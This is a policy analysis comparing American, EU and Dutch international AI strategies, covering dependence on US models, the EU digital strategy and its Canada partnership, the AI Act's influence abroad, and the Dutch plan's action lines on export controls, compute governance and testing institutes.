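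A second argument, from the White House, is that leading in technologies such as AI reduces the risk that a breakthrough will take the United States by surprise. The Action Plan applies this to testing, on the grounds that American models are the most capable and the dangers they present today are therefore likely to be a preview of what adversaries will have soon. This is plausible, and it is hard to see how a country without frontier models could get the same early view. But allies benefit only if Washington tells them what it finds, and the Action Plan leaves that to its discretion.

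Critics object first to allies' dependence on American AI. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, found little in the plan to attract allies. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* goes further, arguing that the plan generally seeks to create dependence on American products and treats partners largely as potential customers or obstacles. The June 2026 order on foreign access to two Anthropic models strengthened this objection, because even an ally that completely trusts American engineers may worry about the next order.

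The other objection concerns shared rules. *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes the administration's attitude to international governance bodies as inconsistent and arguably hostile, while China is courting them. Another analysis from the Atlantic Council calls governance the layer of the AI stack where the United States is weakest, and adds that broad US export controls limit what the country can offer. A buyer of an American package gets chips, models and security software, but no agreed procedure for reporting an accident or common standard for deciding that a model is too dangerous to release.

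Defenders could reply that little is lost by neglecting the forums because they have produced few binding rules, and the slow ratification of the one AI treaty gives this argument some support. But a voluntary code or a shared testing method requires very little of the United States, and it is useful precisely when two friendly governments disagree about a product that one sells to the other.

On balance, relying on a trusted American supplier protects allies well against Chinese espionage but poorly against American mistakes or changes of policy. If every ally runs the same model, they all share its faults. The White House's August 2026 strategy addresses this problem for American security by recommending backup systems that do not share the same vulnerabilities. It cites the nuclear arsenal, which the United States divides among submarines, missiles and bombers so that no single breakthrough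 can defeat it. An ally that took this advice would buy some of its AI from American companies and keep a second source for essential services. Allies can now buy single layers, which makes this easier, provided Washington does not treat using a second supplier as disloyalty.

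## The European Union: the International Digital Strategy of 2025

The European Union wants to be that second source. In its international digital strategy of June 2025, it calls itself a reliable and predictable partner and offers other countries European networks, software and computing power. It is weaker in AI itself, since European companies build few frontier models. The EU has the AI Act and an AI Office that supervises general-purpose models under it, but the strategy makes surprisingly little use of either.

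### Who wrote it and whom it binds

*An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025) is a joint communication from the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, and the High Representative, who runs the EU's common foreign policy. The European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, asked for it in April 2024. The communication, JOIN(2025) 140, is addressed to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national ministers meet. A communication sets out what the Commission intends to do. It is not a law and does not require any member state to change its policy.

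The Commission can't carry out the plan alone, because member states have the embassies, the export credit agencies and most of the defence budgets. They also conduct their own AI diplomacy. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026), in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, found that France, Germany and Poland were the most active, and that India, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had signed the most agreements with individual member states. A partner may therefore be negotiating with both the EU and France on the same subject.

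National ministers responded to the strategy on 20 November 2025 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Advancing the International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025). They welcomed the strategy and supported its main projects, but insisted on "timely and substantive" involvement in the EU's partnerships. They also invited the Commission and the High Representative to assess progress regularly, a commitment missing from the strategy. The ministers referred to AI four times. Three of the references concern technology, industry and infrastructure. In the fourth, the ministers ask the EU to lead on standards for "secure and trustworthy AI", among other technologies.

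### Three objectives and what they mean for AI

The strategy's first objective is to make European technology more competitive through research, foreign investment and exports. The second is to make the EU and its partners more secure, including against cyberattacks and foreign disinformation. The third is to shape global rules and technical standards with a network of partners.

Most of the strategy's passages on AI are about building or selling it. The Commission wants to attract investment and top scientists to Europe and use AI in research. It plans to help trusted partners set up AI Factories, which are publicly supported computing centres for researchers and companies, and to connect them to the European ones. It would give partners access to AI models for projects in health, farming and climate policy. It also wants to use AI to support the EU's foreign and defence policy.

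The passages on reducing risk are shorter and vaguer. The Commission promises to support "a global level playing field for trustworthy AI" and to promote good governance of AI worldwide. It says it is building networks with other regulators on AI, and writes that AI "cannot be reduced to the quest for supremacy". It also notes AI's energy consumption. The strategy lists eight forthcoming actions on emerging technologies. Three concern AI, but only one has much to do with risk: helping African countries with AI strategies and digital governance. The other two cover AI Factories abroad and AI in foreign policy.

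Of the three kinds of AI risk, the strategy covers dependence most clearly. The Commission warns that others could use the EU's technological and economic dependencies as weapons, without naming who might do so. The strategy mentions the misuse of technology in general terms, but its cybersecurity chapter, which covers ransomware, hospitals and transport, does not refer to AI. The Commission later presented a separate *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. The problem with that plan is the EU's dependence on US models, which Euronews noted in the headline of *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (7 July 2026). On faulty systems, the strategy's main text offers little beyond the word "trustworthy", and the more specific material is in the annex.

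### The annex

The European Commission's *Annex to the Joint Communication to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) is a ten-page table of ongoing and planned actions, each with a description, a partner and an indicative timeline. Eight of the actions are listed under artificial intelligence.

| Entry | Partners | Timeline | Does it concern AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on AI safety | Nine countries and three regions | Continuous | Yes |
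| Global Partnership on AI and OECD | Multilateral | Continuous | Partly |
| G7 and G20 | Multilateral | Continuous | Partly, through the Hiroshima process |
| Clean Energy Ministerial | Multilateral | Continuous | No |
| Research under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme | Associated countries | Continuous | No |
| AI for Public Good | Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia-Pacific, Ukraine | Continuous | No |
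| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Africa | Continuous | No |
| GovTech4all, AI for public services | EU and candidate countries | End of 2025 to 2026 | No |

One AI entry deals entirely with risk, and two deal with it in part. Entries with a "continuous" timeline have no deadline to miss. The only AI entry with a date is a pilot project for public administration.

The entry on AI safety is nevertheless more specific than most of what governments publish on the subject. It puts the AI Office in charge of exchanging information, jointly testing general-purpose models, developing tools and benchmarks, and doing research. The AI Office had already signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore and begun exchanges with Japan, South Korea, the UK and Australia. The entry names a risk, an action and a responsible body, but gives no date or budget.

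It also shows signs of haste. Singapore, the only country with a signed arrangement, is missing from the partner column. The Commission counted Australia among the countries with an AI safety institute, although the Australian Government was still planning to establish one in the first half of 2026. The United States is listed as a partner, with no description of what the two sides would do together.

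In June 2026, the European Commission reported on the strategy's first year in a note to ministers, *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026), subtitled "Taking Stock One Year On". The note concludes that the strategy is "on track, with strong delivery". Ministers received it under "any other business" at a meeting on transport, telecoms and energy. It covers AI governance, research and infrastructure but does not mention the AI Office, the safety institutes or any joint test of a model, so ministers could not tell from it whether the AI safety entry had produced anything. Some work may have gone unreported. The EU belongs to the network of testing institutes that completed its first guidance document a month after the note, and testers have good reasons to keep some of their findings private.

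For the G7 and G20, the Commission had promised to work actively on the Hiroshima process and its reporting framework. A year later, it wrote that the EU had supported efforts in the G7 to improve the governance of AI and its use in developing countries, but did not mention the Hiroshima process.

Progress on infrastructure is easier to trace. The annex listed a 2025 summit as a possible launch date for a supercomputing partnership with Latin America and the Caribbean. In June 2026 the Commission reported a network of fourteen centres, seven in each region, which it had financed with Spain. By then, North Macedonia, Serbia and Moldova had each secured an AI Factory Antenna, a smaller site linked to one of the EU's AI Factories. Work on AI with African countries had become more commercial. On 21 May 2026 the Commission brought officials from Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Tanzania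 to Brussels to look for business opportunities and joint investments with European companies.

### Dialogues, partnerships and a package for sale

The EU has several kinds of agreement with other countries, and it is hard to tell from their names what they do. The strategy's footnotes list the partners under each kind.

| Instrument | Partners in June 2025 | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
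| Trade and Technology Council | United States, India | The American council is no longer active |
| Digital Partnership | Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada | Brazil in negotiation by June 2026; UK proposed that November |
| Digital Dialogue | Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Australia, Western Balkans | Kenya and Morocco joined |
| Cyber Dialogue | India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, United States, Ukraine, UK | New rounds with Ukraine, the UK, Japan and Brazil |
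| Security and Defence Partnership | UK, Norway, Moldova, South Korea, Japan, Albania, North Macedonia | Canada, India, Iceland, Ghana and Australia joined |

The EU usually starts with a digital dialogue, in which officials compare policies and look for projects, as the EU and Kenya now do on secure infrastructure, data and AI. A Digital Partnership adds a council of ministers from both sides and a list of joint actions. Canada had a dialogue before its partnership, and Brazil is following the same route. The UK may form a partnership without a dialogue first. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reports on plans that cover AI and cybersecurity.

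Cyber dialogues are narrower, and diplomats and security officials use them to discuss threats, training, cyber defence and how to hold states responsible for attacks. If criminals used AI to break into hospitals in two countries, a cyber dialogue would be the natural place to discuss it, although a yearly meeting cannot replace an emergency contact. Security and Defence Partnerships cover military cooperation and hybrid threats, and the Commission reports that they increasingly include AI. In these partnerships, the strategy treats AI mainly as a technology that European defence companies can develop.

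The EU and the United States used to have a Trade and Technology Council, where ministers dealt with trade and technology together. Blablová and colleagues report that the council is no longer active, and that in April 2026 the Commission was talking to the US government about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets. For now, the EU's weakest formal channel is with the United States, even though it depends on US models more than on any other country's.

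The Commission also plans to connect the Digital Partnerships through a Digital Partnership Network, where Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India could discuss common problems with the EU as a group. This would be useful for AI safety, because they could discuss the same American model together instead of in five separate exchanges. In June 2026, however, the Commission was still setting the network up. Ministers had suggested that it meet regularly at both political and technical level, but it will start at technical level. The Commission gave supply chains, standards and digital governance as examples of what it might discuss. AI safety would fit under digital governance, but no one has promised to include it.

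The commercial part of the strategy is the EU Tech Business Offer, a package of European technology and training for other countries. EU diplomats and national embassies first coordinate in a partner country, in some cases through the "Informal Digital Hubs" in Brazil, Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania. They then combine the components the country needs, such as cables, mobile networks, digital identity systems or AI software. European companies supply these components. Development banks and export credit agencies help with the financing, which comes from existing programmes and private investors.

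The EU's package resembles the American export programme, but it is modular from the start, so a buyer need not take every layer. The Commission also does not threaten tariffs against countries that buy elsewhere. It does set conditions for countries that want to join the EU, and expects them to pass laws that exclude or restrict high-risk suppliers of 5G equipment. So far it has measured the offer's success largely by activity, such as the more than 300 participants and hundreds of business meetings it counted at an event in Jakarta in May 2026.

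### What the partnership with Canada promises on AI safety

Canada is a good test of a Digital Partnership because it has an AI safety institute, shares the EU's worries about dependence and wants closer ties. If the EU can't agree on firm commitments with Canada, it is unlikely to do so with Brazil or India.

The partnership's founding text of 2023, published by the Government of Canada, describes it as voluntary. The text creates no legal rights or obligations and has no financial implications, and each side pays its own costs. Its annex lists seven possible actions on AI. The two sides could compare their rules, exchange information about the risks and benefits of generative AI, coordinate their positions in international bodies, and share information on how they enforce their laws. They could also explore recognising each other's conformity assessments, the checks that show whether a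 product meets legal requirements. Ministers were to meet every year.

Canada and the European Union held the first meeting of their Digital Partnership on 8 December 2025, about two years after establishing it. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) has one main sentence on AI safety. The two sides plan to "deepen bilateral engagement" between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the AI Office, and may later agree on more detailed cooperation on safety research. They also plan to keep working together in the network of institutes. Neither side commits to sharing test results, warning the other about a dangerous model or carrying out a particular joint evaluation.

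The ministers signed a memorandum on AI the same day. It reaffirms their commitment to responsible AI, but most of the planned work is on adoption, skills, standards and research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025). By comparison, a memorandum between Canada and Australia deals specifically with AI safety. According to the Australian Government, it includes exchanges on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, and joint research on reducing the risks of advanced AI.

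The EU–Canada joint statement went through formal approval in Brussels. An entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Joint Statement with annexes of the first meeting* (2025) shows that the file went to the Council as a "non-binding instrument". Member states therefore have a say even over texts that commit the EU to very little.

The EU and Canada have made slow progress on conformity assessments. In 2023 they planned to "explore" mutual recognition. In December 2025 they planned "exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of assessments for products that use AI, following the AI Act's procedure. *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) reports that they committed to work towards mutual recognition of AI safety assessments at a summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026. The wording has become somewhat firmer over three years, but a Canadian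 company still cannot rely on a Canadian certificate to satisfy the AI Act.

Mutual recognition is hard because the EU, in accepting a Canadian assessment, has to trust that the Canadian assessor applies European requirements as strictly as a European one would. Canada has no equivalent of the AI Act. Certifying a product that uses AI, such as a medical device, also differs from working out what an attacker might do with a frontier model, so mutual recognition would not replace cooperation between the two testing bodies.

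The same summit produced quicker results in other areas. *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) reports that Canada had joined the EU's supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers and companies access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful computers. Negotiators also finished a digital trade agreement and a competition agreement. According to Scott, these were the only three technology announcements that had moved beyond proposals. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) also promised to work together on the infrastructure behind AI, including "trusted and sovereign" cloud services and computing. The partnership is becoming a serious way to address technological dependence, but its promises on faulty AI systems are still mostly plans.

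### The AI Act as a model for others

For years, EU officials hoped their digital laws would spread through the "Brussels effect". Foreign companies that want to sell in Europe adapt to European rules, and some find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere. Foreign governments may then write similar laws. The EU's data protection law is the usual example.

In their 2023 conclusions, national ministers asked that digital partnerships build support for EU positions to promote the principles behind EU regulation, Agence Europe reported. According to an analysis on the trade and development website eTrade for all, the 2025 strategy gives less prominence to spreading EU rules and more to matters such as submarine cables.

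The change is especially noticeable for AI. The Commission names its laws on online platforms, digital markets, data protection and product cybersecurity, but does not mention the AI Act in the strategy or its annex. In the passage on platforms, it promises to keep promoting the EU's regulatory approach abroad. It also offers to help candidate countries adopt the platform laws, but makes no similar offer for AI. The EU later decided to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which made the law even harder to recommend to others.

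In *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution of 20 May on AI and trade, the European Parliament asked the EU to defend the AI Act internationally as a benchmark for safety and transparency. It asked the Commission to implement the digital strategy through common positions in the G7, G20, OECD and UN, and through structured cooperation between regulators. The resolution passed by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, 2026). It doesn't bind the Commission, but it makes AI safety a purpose of the strategy more plainly than the Commission had.

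Members of the European Parliament proposed that as many countries as possible accept a "global minimum floor of protections" against the most serious risks, while a smaller coalition that shares the EU's approach would move faster towards higher standards. The plan is sensible, because the EU could wait indefinitely for every country to accept the AI Act. But the bodies Parliament suggested for the minimum floor, the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD and UNESCO, work mainly through voluntary principles, and the United States is leaving UNESCO, so a floor agreed there would not bind the companies that build most frontier models.

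The AI Act can influence those companies more directly, because they want European customers. *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, an October 2026 opinion piece in EUalive, argues that the law's first enforcement moves show how rights can give Europe leverage even though it produces almost no frontier models. This influence on companies is probably the stronger part of the Brussels effect for AI. If the AI Office makes a developer fix a dangerous flaw for European users, it may well fix the flaw for users elsewhere, whether or not their governments have copied the law. Partners would benefit more if the Commission also arranged to tell them what it had found. The Dutch cabinet has since called for a more assertive EU external policy on AI.

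### Does commerce crowd out risk?

These documents support the criticism that commercial aims have crowded out AI risk. Competitiveness is the first objective, and most of the AI actions are about research, infrastructure or sales. For the 2026 note, the Commission chose five concrete achievements of its partnerships, none of which makes an AI system safer: a working group on submarine cables, a 6G project, quantum research, electronic signatures and an office to help Indian technology workers move to the EU.

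The Commission would answer that the EU cannot protect itself or influence others without an industry of its own. It cites former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy, which largely blames Europe's productivity gap with the United States on weaker innovation and growth in technology. The Commission also warns that countries slow to master AI may undermine their own sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied at the launch that competitiveness was the only aim. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the International Digital Strategy*, she presented the EU as a stable partner at a difficult time and the strategy as the answer to the leaders' request for more influence over global digital affairs.

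Washington's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models strengthened this argument, because a European supplier would then have been more useful to European customers than any agreement on AI safety. Industrial policy is therefore one way to reduce the risk of dependence, and it would be unfair to count every computing project as a distraction.

But the plan can increase dependence on foreign investors and suppliers. The Commission wants to attract foreign investment, and according to Blablová and colleagues, foreign capital, led by American investors, already finances most of Europe's new AI data centres. Control over a centre depends on the terms that each member state negotiates. Nearly every project uses Nvidia hardware, so a country that accepts European help with computing may still need American chips. Blablová and colleagues also warn that some European research programmes and suppliers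 take part in systems in China and Israel that may have links to surveillance or military use. They recommend that foreign cooperation complement European capacity, not replace it.

Two days before the Commission presented its strategy, the European Parliament's industry committee voted by 63 to five for more technological sovereignty and less reliance on other countries. Science|Business expected a conflict with the Commission, which was proposing more international cooperation. The full Parliament adopted its position in January 2026 by 471 votes to 68. In the Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, members singled out reliance on foreign companies and single providers as a danger. Both institutions want fewer dangerous dependencies, but the Commission is more willing to use foreign money and technology to reduce them.

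Neither position addresses AI systems that fail. A model trained in Europe on a European supercomputer can give dangerous medical advice or help an attacker as easily as an American one. The Commission could correct much of this imbalance without giving up its commercial plans, because the AI Office already has the mandate and the contacts. The Commission could set a date for signing safety arrangements with Canada and Japan, as it has with Singapore, and tell ministers in its next progress report which models the partners had tested together.

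## The Netherlands: an international strategy for AI alone

On 3 July 2026, the Dutch cabinet sent parliament an international strategy devoted entirely to AI, which the European Commission's international digital strategy had treated as one subject among many. The twelve-page *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* covers misuse, faulty systems and dependence on foreign suppliers, a wider range of AI risks than the American or European plans address. Its proposals for dealing with these risks are less impressive, because the cabinet is firm about powers it already has but tentative about almost everything new.

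### From a motion to a strategy

The strategy began with a motion in the House of Representatives on 14 May 2024. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues (2024) noted that most advanced AI development takes place outside Europe. They warned of automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance, large-scale disinformation and people losing control of advanced autonomous systems. They asked the government to analyse these threats and to write an international AI strategy in addition to its International Cyber Strategy. The new strategy was to focus narrowly on the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of "disruptive autonomous systems" around the world.

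The four members of parliament evidently thought the 2023–2028 cyber strategy left this work undone. Ministers later came to a similar view, writing in December 2025 that the Netherlands had been a pioneer of cyber diplomacy for ten years but that AI needed a broader approach.

The two Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator delivered the threat analysis in December 2024. They concluded that AI would probably strengthen nearly every existing threat to the Netherlands, but they were much less worried about autonomous AI gaining control over people. Senator Nicolaï (2026) recalls in a list of questions, *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, that the three bodies rated the chance of this affecting national security as "very small" and expected people with bad intentions to matter most in the following years. So before ministers began drafting, their own services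 had played down the risk that the motion most wanted diplomats to work on.

In June 2025 the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which advises the government on foreign policy, published a report on AI, power and democratic values. It had five recommendations:

1. Keep the EU's digital laws and make them work, while supporting European industry.
2. Lead a group of European countries, above all with France and Germany, that would build AI capacity of their own.
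3. Bring domestic and foreign policy on AI into line.
4. Take the lead in a number of existing international forums.
5. Work more closely with like-minded countries in the Global South on AI sovereignty.

In the *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), Dutch ministers fully endorsed the council's analysis but answered most of its recommendations by listing what the Netherlands was already doing. They cited innovation pacts with Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and a new consortium for shared digital infrastructure with Germany, France and Italy. They admitted that cooperation with the Global South needed more work, and left the choice of which forums to lead for the strategy.

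The strategy survived a change of government. David van Weel started work on it as foreign minister and called the Netherlands "one of the first countries working on this", according to IO+'s *Netherlands to draft an AI strategy to shape global governance*. Rob Jetten became prime minister in February 2026 and gave Willemijn Aerdts a new post covering the digital economy and sovereignty. She signed the finished strategy with foreign minister Berendsen and trade minister Sjoerdsma.

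Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) tell the Senate in their covering letter, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, that the strategy carries out the 2024 motion. That claim is generous, because the motion asked for diplomacy against disruptive autonomous systems, while the cabinet's plan puts exports and investment first. Outside a passage on weapons, no action line deals with people losing control of an autonomous system.

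### Three goals and twelve action lines

The cabinet's three goals are competitiveness, sovereignty, and the responsible and safe use of AI. It considers competitiveness necessary for staying relevant, and sees sovereignty as a way to protect Dutch interests and safe use as a way to protect Dutch values. Each goal has four action lines.

| Line | Subject | Main plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Investment | Joint European projects, AI infrastructure and chip design |
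| 1.2 | Market access | Help from embassies and trade missions for Dutch AI companies |
| 1.3 | Innovation | Joint development, test sites and exchange of talent |
| 1.4 | Sustainability | Energy-efficient AI and green data centres |
| 2.1 | Dependence | Open and European language models; secure access to AI that Europe lacks |
| 2.2 | Supply chain | Partnerships with countries that are strong in chips, raw materials or cloud services |
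| 2.3 | EU foreign policy | A more assertive EU, with AI in its foreign, security and defence policy |
| 2.4 | Strategic capabilities | Export controls, protection of knowledge, compute governance |
| 3.1 | Norms | Support for three existing texts, through a few coalitions |
| 3.2 | Technical standards | A larger Dutch role, and training for other countries |
| 3.3 | Rights and resilience | Shared practice, the network of testing institutes, possibly a Dutch institute |
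| 3.4 | Threats | Agreements on safe development, access and crisis response |

The Dutch government's English announcement of the strategy opened with a "safe, fair and responsible AI transition" and shared values, while the Dutch text puts competitiveness first. Both are accurate, but a foreign diplomat who read only the announcement might expect safety to take up more than a third of the plan.

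Under line 3.2, the cabinet wants technical standards that make AI systems safer and more transparent, and it hopes a reputation for both will help sell Dutch and European AI abroad. It also supports a training programme on AI standards and an international network of standards bodies and policymakers. Standards are a sensible focus for a small country because engineers can apply them directly, whereas a declaration of principles leaves them to guess what to build.

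### Export controls and compute governance

Line 2.4 contains the cabinet's most coercive measures. The cabinet will use Dutch and European security powers to stop buyers from using AI technology in unwanted ways. It will control exports of AI applications with both civilian and military uses, act against the leakage of advanced AI knowledge, and carefully screen foreign investment in sensitive AI companies. The state can refuse a licence or block a takeover without another country's cooperation.

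Compute governance needs cooperation from other countries. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a few manufacturers and sit in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Officials can therefore track them more easily than software, which anyone can copy. A government could register large chip purchases, require data centres to report very large training runs, or license the operators. The cabinet mentions none of these options, but it wants to explore "responsible use and oversight" of powerful AI infrastructure with like-minded countries, to limit the risks of misuse and escalation.

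Good objections to the idea remain even if everyone agrees to it. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so any threshold soon becomes outdated. A trained model can also run on far less hardware than its training required. Customers doing nothing wrong may still not want a government to know what they are computing.

A coalition of like-minded countries without the United States and China would supervise only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures. The Netherlands has some influence further up the supply chain because makers of advanced chips need ASML's machines. This could make the country a valuable member of a wider system of supervision. The cabinet presents the chip industry as a source of diplomatic advantage but does not connect it with compute governance.

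The Netherlands could start with a domestic duty to report large training runs. This duty would fit in the Dutch plans for computing power and data centres, which should follow in the first quarter of 2027. Dutch diplomats would then have a working example to show other governments.

### Fewer forums, but which ones?

The cabinet complains that AI forums have multiplied without achieving much. Under line 3.1, it will therefore concentrate on "a limited number of strategic coalitions" and on the multilateral processes most likely to spread European norms. It will assess what each initiative adds and where initiatives overlap, and work with EU partners to reduce duplication.

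Choosing among forums is right for a country with a limited number of diplomats, but the cabinet does not name any forum it will leave or give less time to. A footnote in the strategy lists the Council of Europe's AI convention, the UN, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Freedom Online Coalition as places to win support. Work on military AI also involves NATO, more UN work and REAIM, the series of conferences on responsible military AI that the Netherlands started in 2023. In December 2025 ministers said they would use the strategy to choose, but they have postponed the choice again.

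With like-minded partners, the Dutch cabinet will promote the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI as reference points for AI norms. The AI Act is binding law in the EU, the convention is a treaty that has yet to take effect, and the recommendation is voluntary. The United States is leaving two of the channels for this cooperation, UNESCO and the Freedom Online Coalition. The strategy notes that the Netherlands founded the coalition with the United States in The Hague in 2011, but doesn't mention the American departure.

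The Dutch record is strongest on military AI. The Netherlands introduced the first UN resolution on the subject in 2024, and it has chaired the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. It now wants to start joint research with like-minded countries, defence institutes and companies on the conditions for responsible military use. In their December 2025 letter, ministers said they expected little international rule-making soon because several major powers pay little attention to the effort.

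### Testing models and responding to a crisis

Under line 3.3, Dutch diplomats will use international bodies and bilateral talks to raise the risks of discrimination, disinformation, foreign interference and excessive reliance on AI systems. They will also share tools such as the algorithm register, in which Dutch public bodies publish information about the algorithms they use.

Two other sentences in the strategy are more relevant to faulty AI systems. The cabinet "will seek to join" the international network of AI testing institutes, and it is exploring whether a Dutch AI safety institute would be desirable and feasible, given the bodies that already advise the state on AI. Seeking to join before deciding on an institute is a little awkward, because a country without a testing body has less to contribute to the network. The EU's AI Office already takes part, which gives the Netherlands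 some indirect access to the discussions. A Dutch institute would let the country's own experts check developers' safety claims without waiting for results from the UK, the US or the EU.

Line 3.4, which is only two sentences long, comes closest to what the 2024 motion requested. The Netherlands will cooperate internationally to spot, prevent and limit advanced cyberattacks, disinformation, foreign interference and risky military uses of AI. In multilateral bodies and coalitions, it will work for agreements on safe AI development, access and use, on transparency, and on effective crisis response.

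Any one of those agreements would be a major achievement. To prepare for a crisis, governments would have to agree on who must warn whom and how quickly, what evidence a developer must hand over, and who may order a system to be stopped. The cabinet proposes no answers to these questions and no forum for negotiating them. The Netherlands would be a credible host for such talks, given its experience in cyber diplomacy, and it already helps lead a UN group on basic cyber capacities.

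### What the verbs promise

The table grades the main promises in these four lines on the scale from the first section.

| Promise | Dutch verb | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls and investment screening (2.4) | "zet in" (uses) | Fairly firm: a clear action backed by legal powers, but no date |
| Compute governance (2.4) | "verkent" (explores) | Weak: study only |
| Support for the AI Act, convention and UNESCO text (3.1) | "draagt uit" (promotes) | Medium: a clear action and a year, 2027, but no target |
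| A few selected coalitions (3.1) | "richt" (directs) | Weak: no list, so nobody can check it |
| Joining the network of institutes (3.3) | "zal aansluiting zoeken" (will seek to join) | Medium: a result anyone can check, but no date |
| A Dutch safety institute (3.3) | "verkent" (explores) | Weak: study only |
| Agreements on safety, access and crises (3.4) | "zet in op" (aims for) | Weak: broad aims with no forum or date |

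The cabinet also "explores" how to play a more active part in technical standards. Compute governance, the safety institute and this larger role in standards are among the few plans that would add something new on safety, but the cabinet promises only to study these three. It uses its firmest wording for work that Dutch officials already do. Several ministries wrote the text together and each keeps its own responsibilities, so existing policy was probably the easiest thing to agree on.

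None of the twelve lines has a budget. The only years given, 2027 and 2029, are when the Netherlands will chair an international body, and the cabinet does not say what it wants to achieve by the end of either. The only regular check is a progress report to parliament every two years. The cabinet will also use the report to reconsider its goals in light of new technology, which is useful, but the first one would not arrive until July 2028, counting from publication.

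### Safety, sovereignty and access

The cabinet includes "securing access to the most advanced AI models" in its definition of sovereignty. Those models are mostly American, so relying on them means giving up some control, but the cabinet also sees access as a matter of safety. AI makes cyberattacks larger and more complex, it argues, and defenders need to use AI well to resist them. By this reasoning, a country cut off from the best models would be less safe as well as less sovereign.

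The Netherlands therefore wants to reduce the riskiest dependencies, keep access to foreign models where Europe has none as good, and hold on to the parts of the supply chain that others need. With EU partners, it will seek access with safeguards for safety, reliability and fundamental rights. These aims can work together, but they conflict in at least three places.

Access may require giving up some independence. In June 2026, shortly before publishing the strategy, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) presents membership as a way to make the supply chain more resilient and keep the country's leading role in chips. At the same time, the government was objecting to the Match Act, an American export-control bill that it believes infringes its strategic autonomy. According to IO+'s *Netherlands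 joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, the alliance gives the two governments a place to negotiate that dispute but does not settle it. ASML is the Netherlands' best bargaining asset, and the American government wants influence over how the Dutch use it.

Wanting access to a model can also weaken a government's safety demands. If the Netherlands urgently needs an American model, the developer knows the Dutch will hesitate to insist on another month of testing. The EU has more leverage, because a developer that refuses its conditions loses access to a market of 450 million fairly wealthy consumers. The Dutch are therefore much better off setting such conditions through the EU than alone.

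The third conflict concerns open models. Under line 2.1, the cabinet encourages open and European language models, because a hospital or ministry that can run a model on its own computers need not fear a foreign order to switch it off. Under line 2.4, it wants to prevent advanced AI knowledge from leaking to the wrong users. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can withdraw them and export controls come too late. This hardly matters for small models, but for a future European frontier model the cabinet would have to decide which aim comes first, and it has not indicated how it would decide.

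The Netherlands promises to weigh economic interests, security and the rule of law together when choosing partners, but does not rank them. Ministries have also been analysing which dependencies are dangerous, but ministers said in December 2025 that they would disclose little because the findings are sensitive. They have good reason for secrecy, since a published list of weak points would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. But the secrecy also prevents parliament from judging whether a new deal with an American supplier makes these dependencies better or worse.

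A national testing institute would serve all three aims. It would help Dutch experts learn more about the models the country uses, let ministers choose between suppliers on evidence, and give developers a reason to grant early access. These benefits are a strong argument for moving beyond exploring the idea.

### Partners and an envoy

The strategy refers to "like-minded" countries throughout but does not list them, though other documents do. In December 2025, ministers suggested the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Japan as partners for building AI capacity, and also called cooperation with the United States essential. But at the AI summit in New Delhi two months later, Dick Schoof, then prime minister, wanted middle powers and other like-minded countries to develop AI together without the United States or China, according to ThePrint's *In Delhi for AI Summit, Dutch PM Schoof calls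 for global collaboration* (2026). The July strategy falls between these positions. Under it, the Netherlands will keep up with the leaders in AI "where possible and desirable" and seek cooperation with like-minded middle powers.

The most detailed plan for such cooperation came from the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank on international relations. Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes (2026), in *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World*, propose "trusted AI partnerships" to give countries an alternative to closed American and Chinese systems. A partnership could combine six elements, depending on what the partner needs:

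- exchange of talent and training;
- governance, regulation and auditing;
- AI applications for sectors such as farming, health and cyber security;
- infrastructure such as chips and data centres;
- critical raw materials;
- a "human-centred approach", which includes transparency and freedom to change suppliers.

They distinguish two groups of partners. With technologically advanced countries, the Netherlands would develop parts of the AI supply chain and a common position on governance. It would offer developing countries alternatives to the dominant models and help with regulation and auditing. Their main examples of countries to approach are Indonesia, South Africa, India and Brazil.

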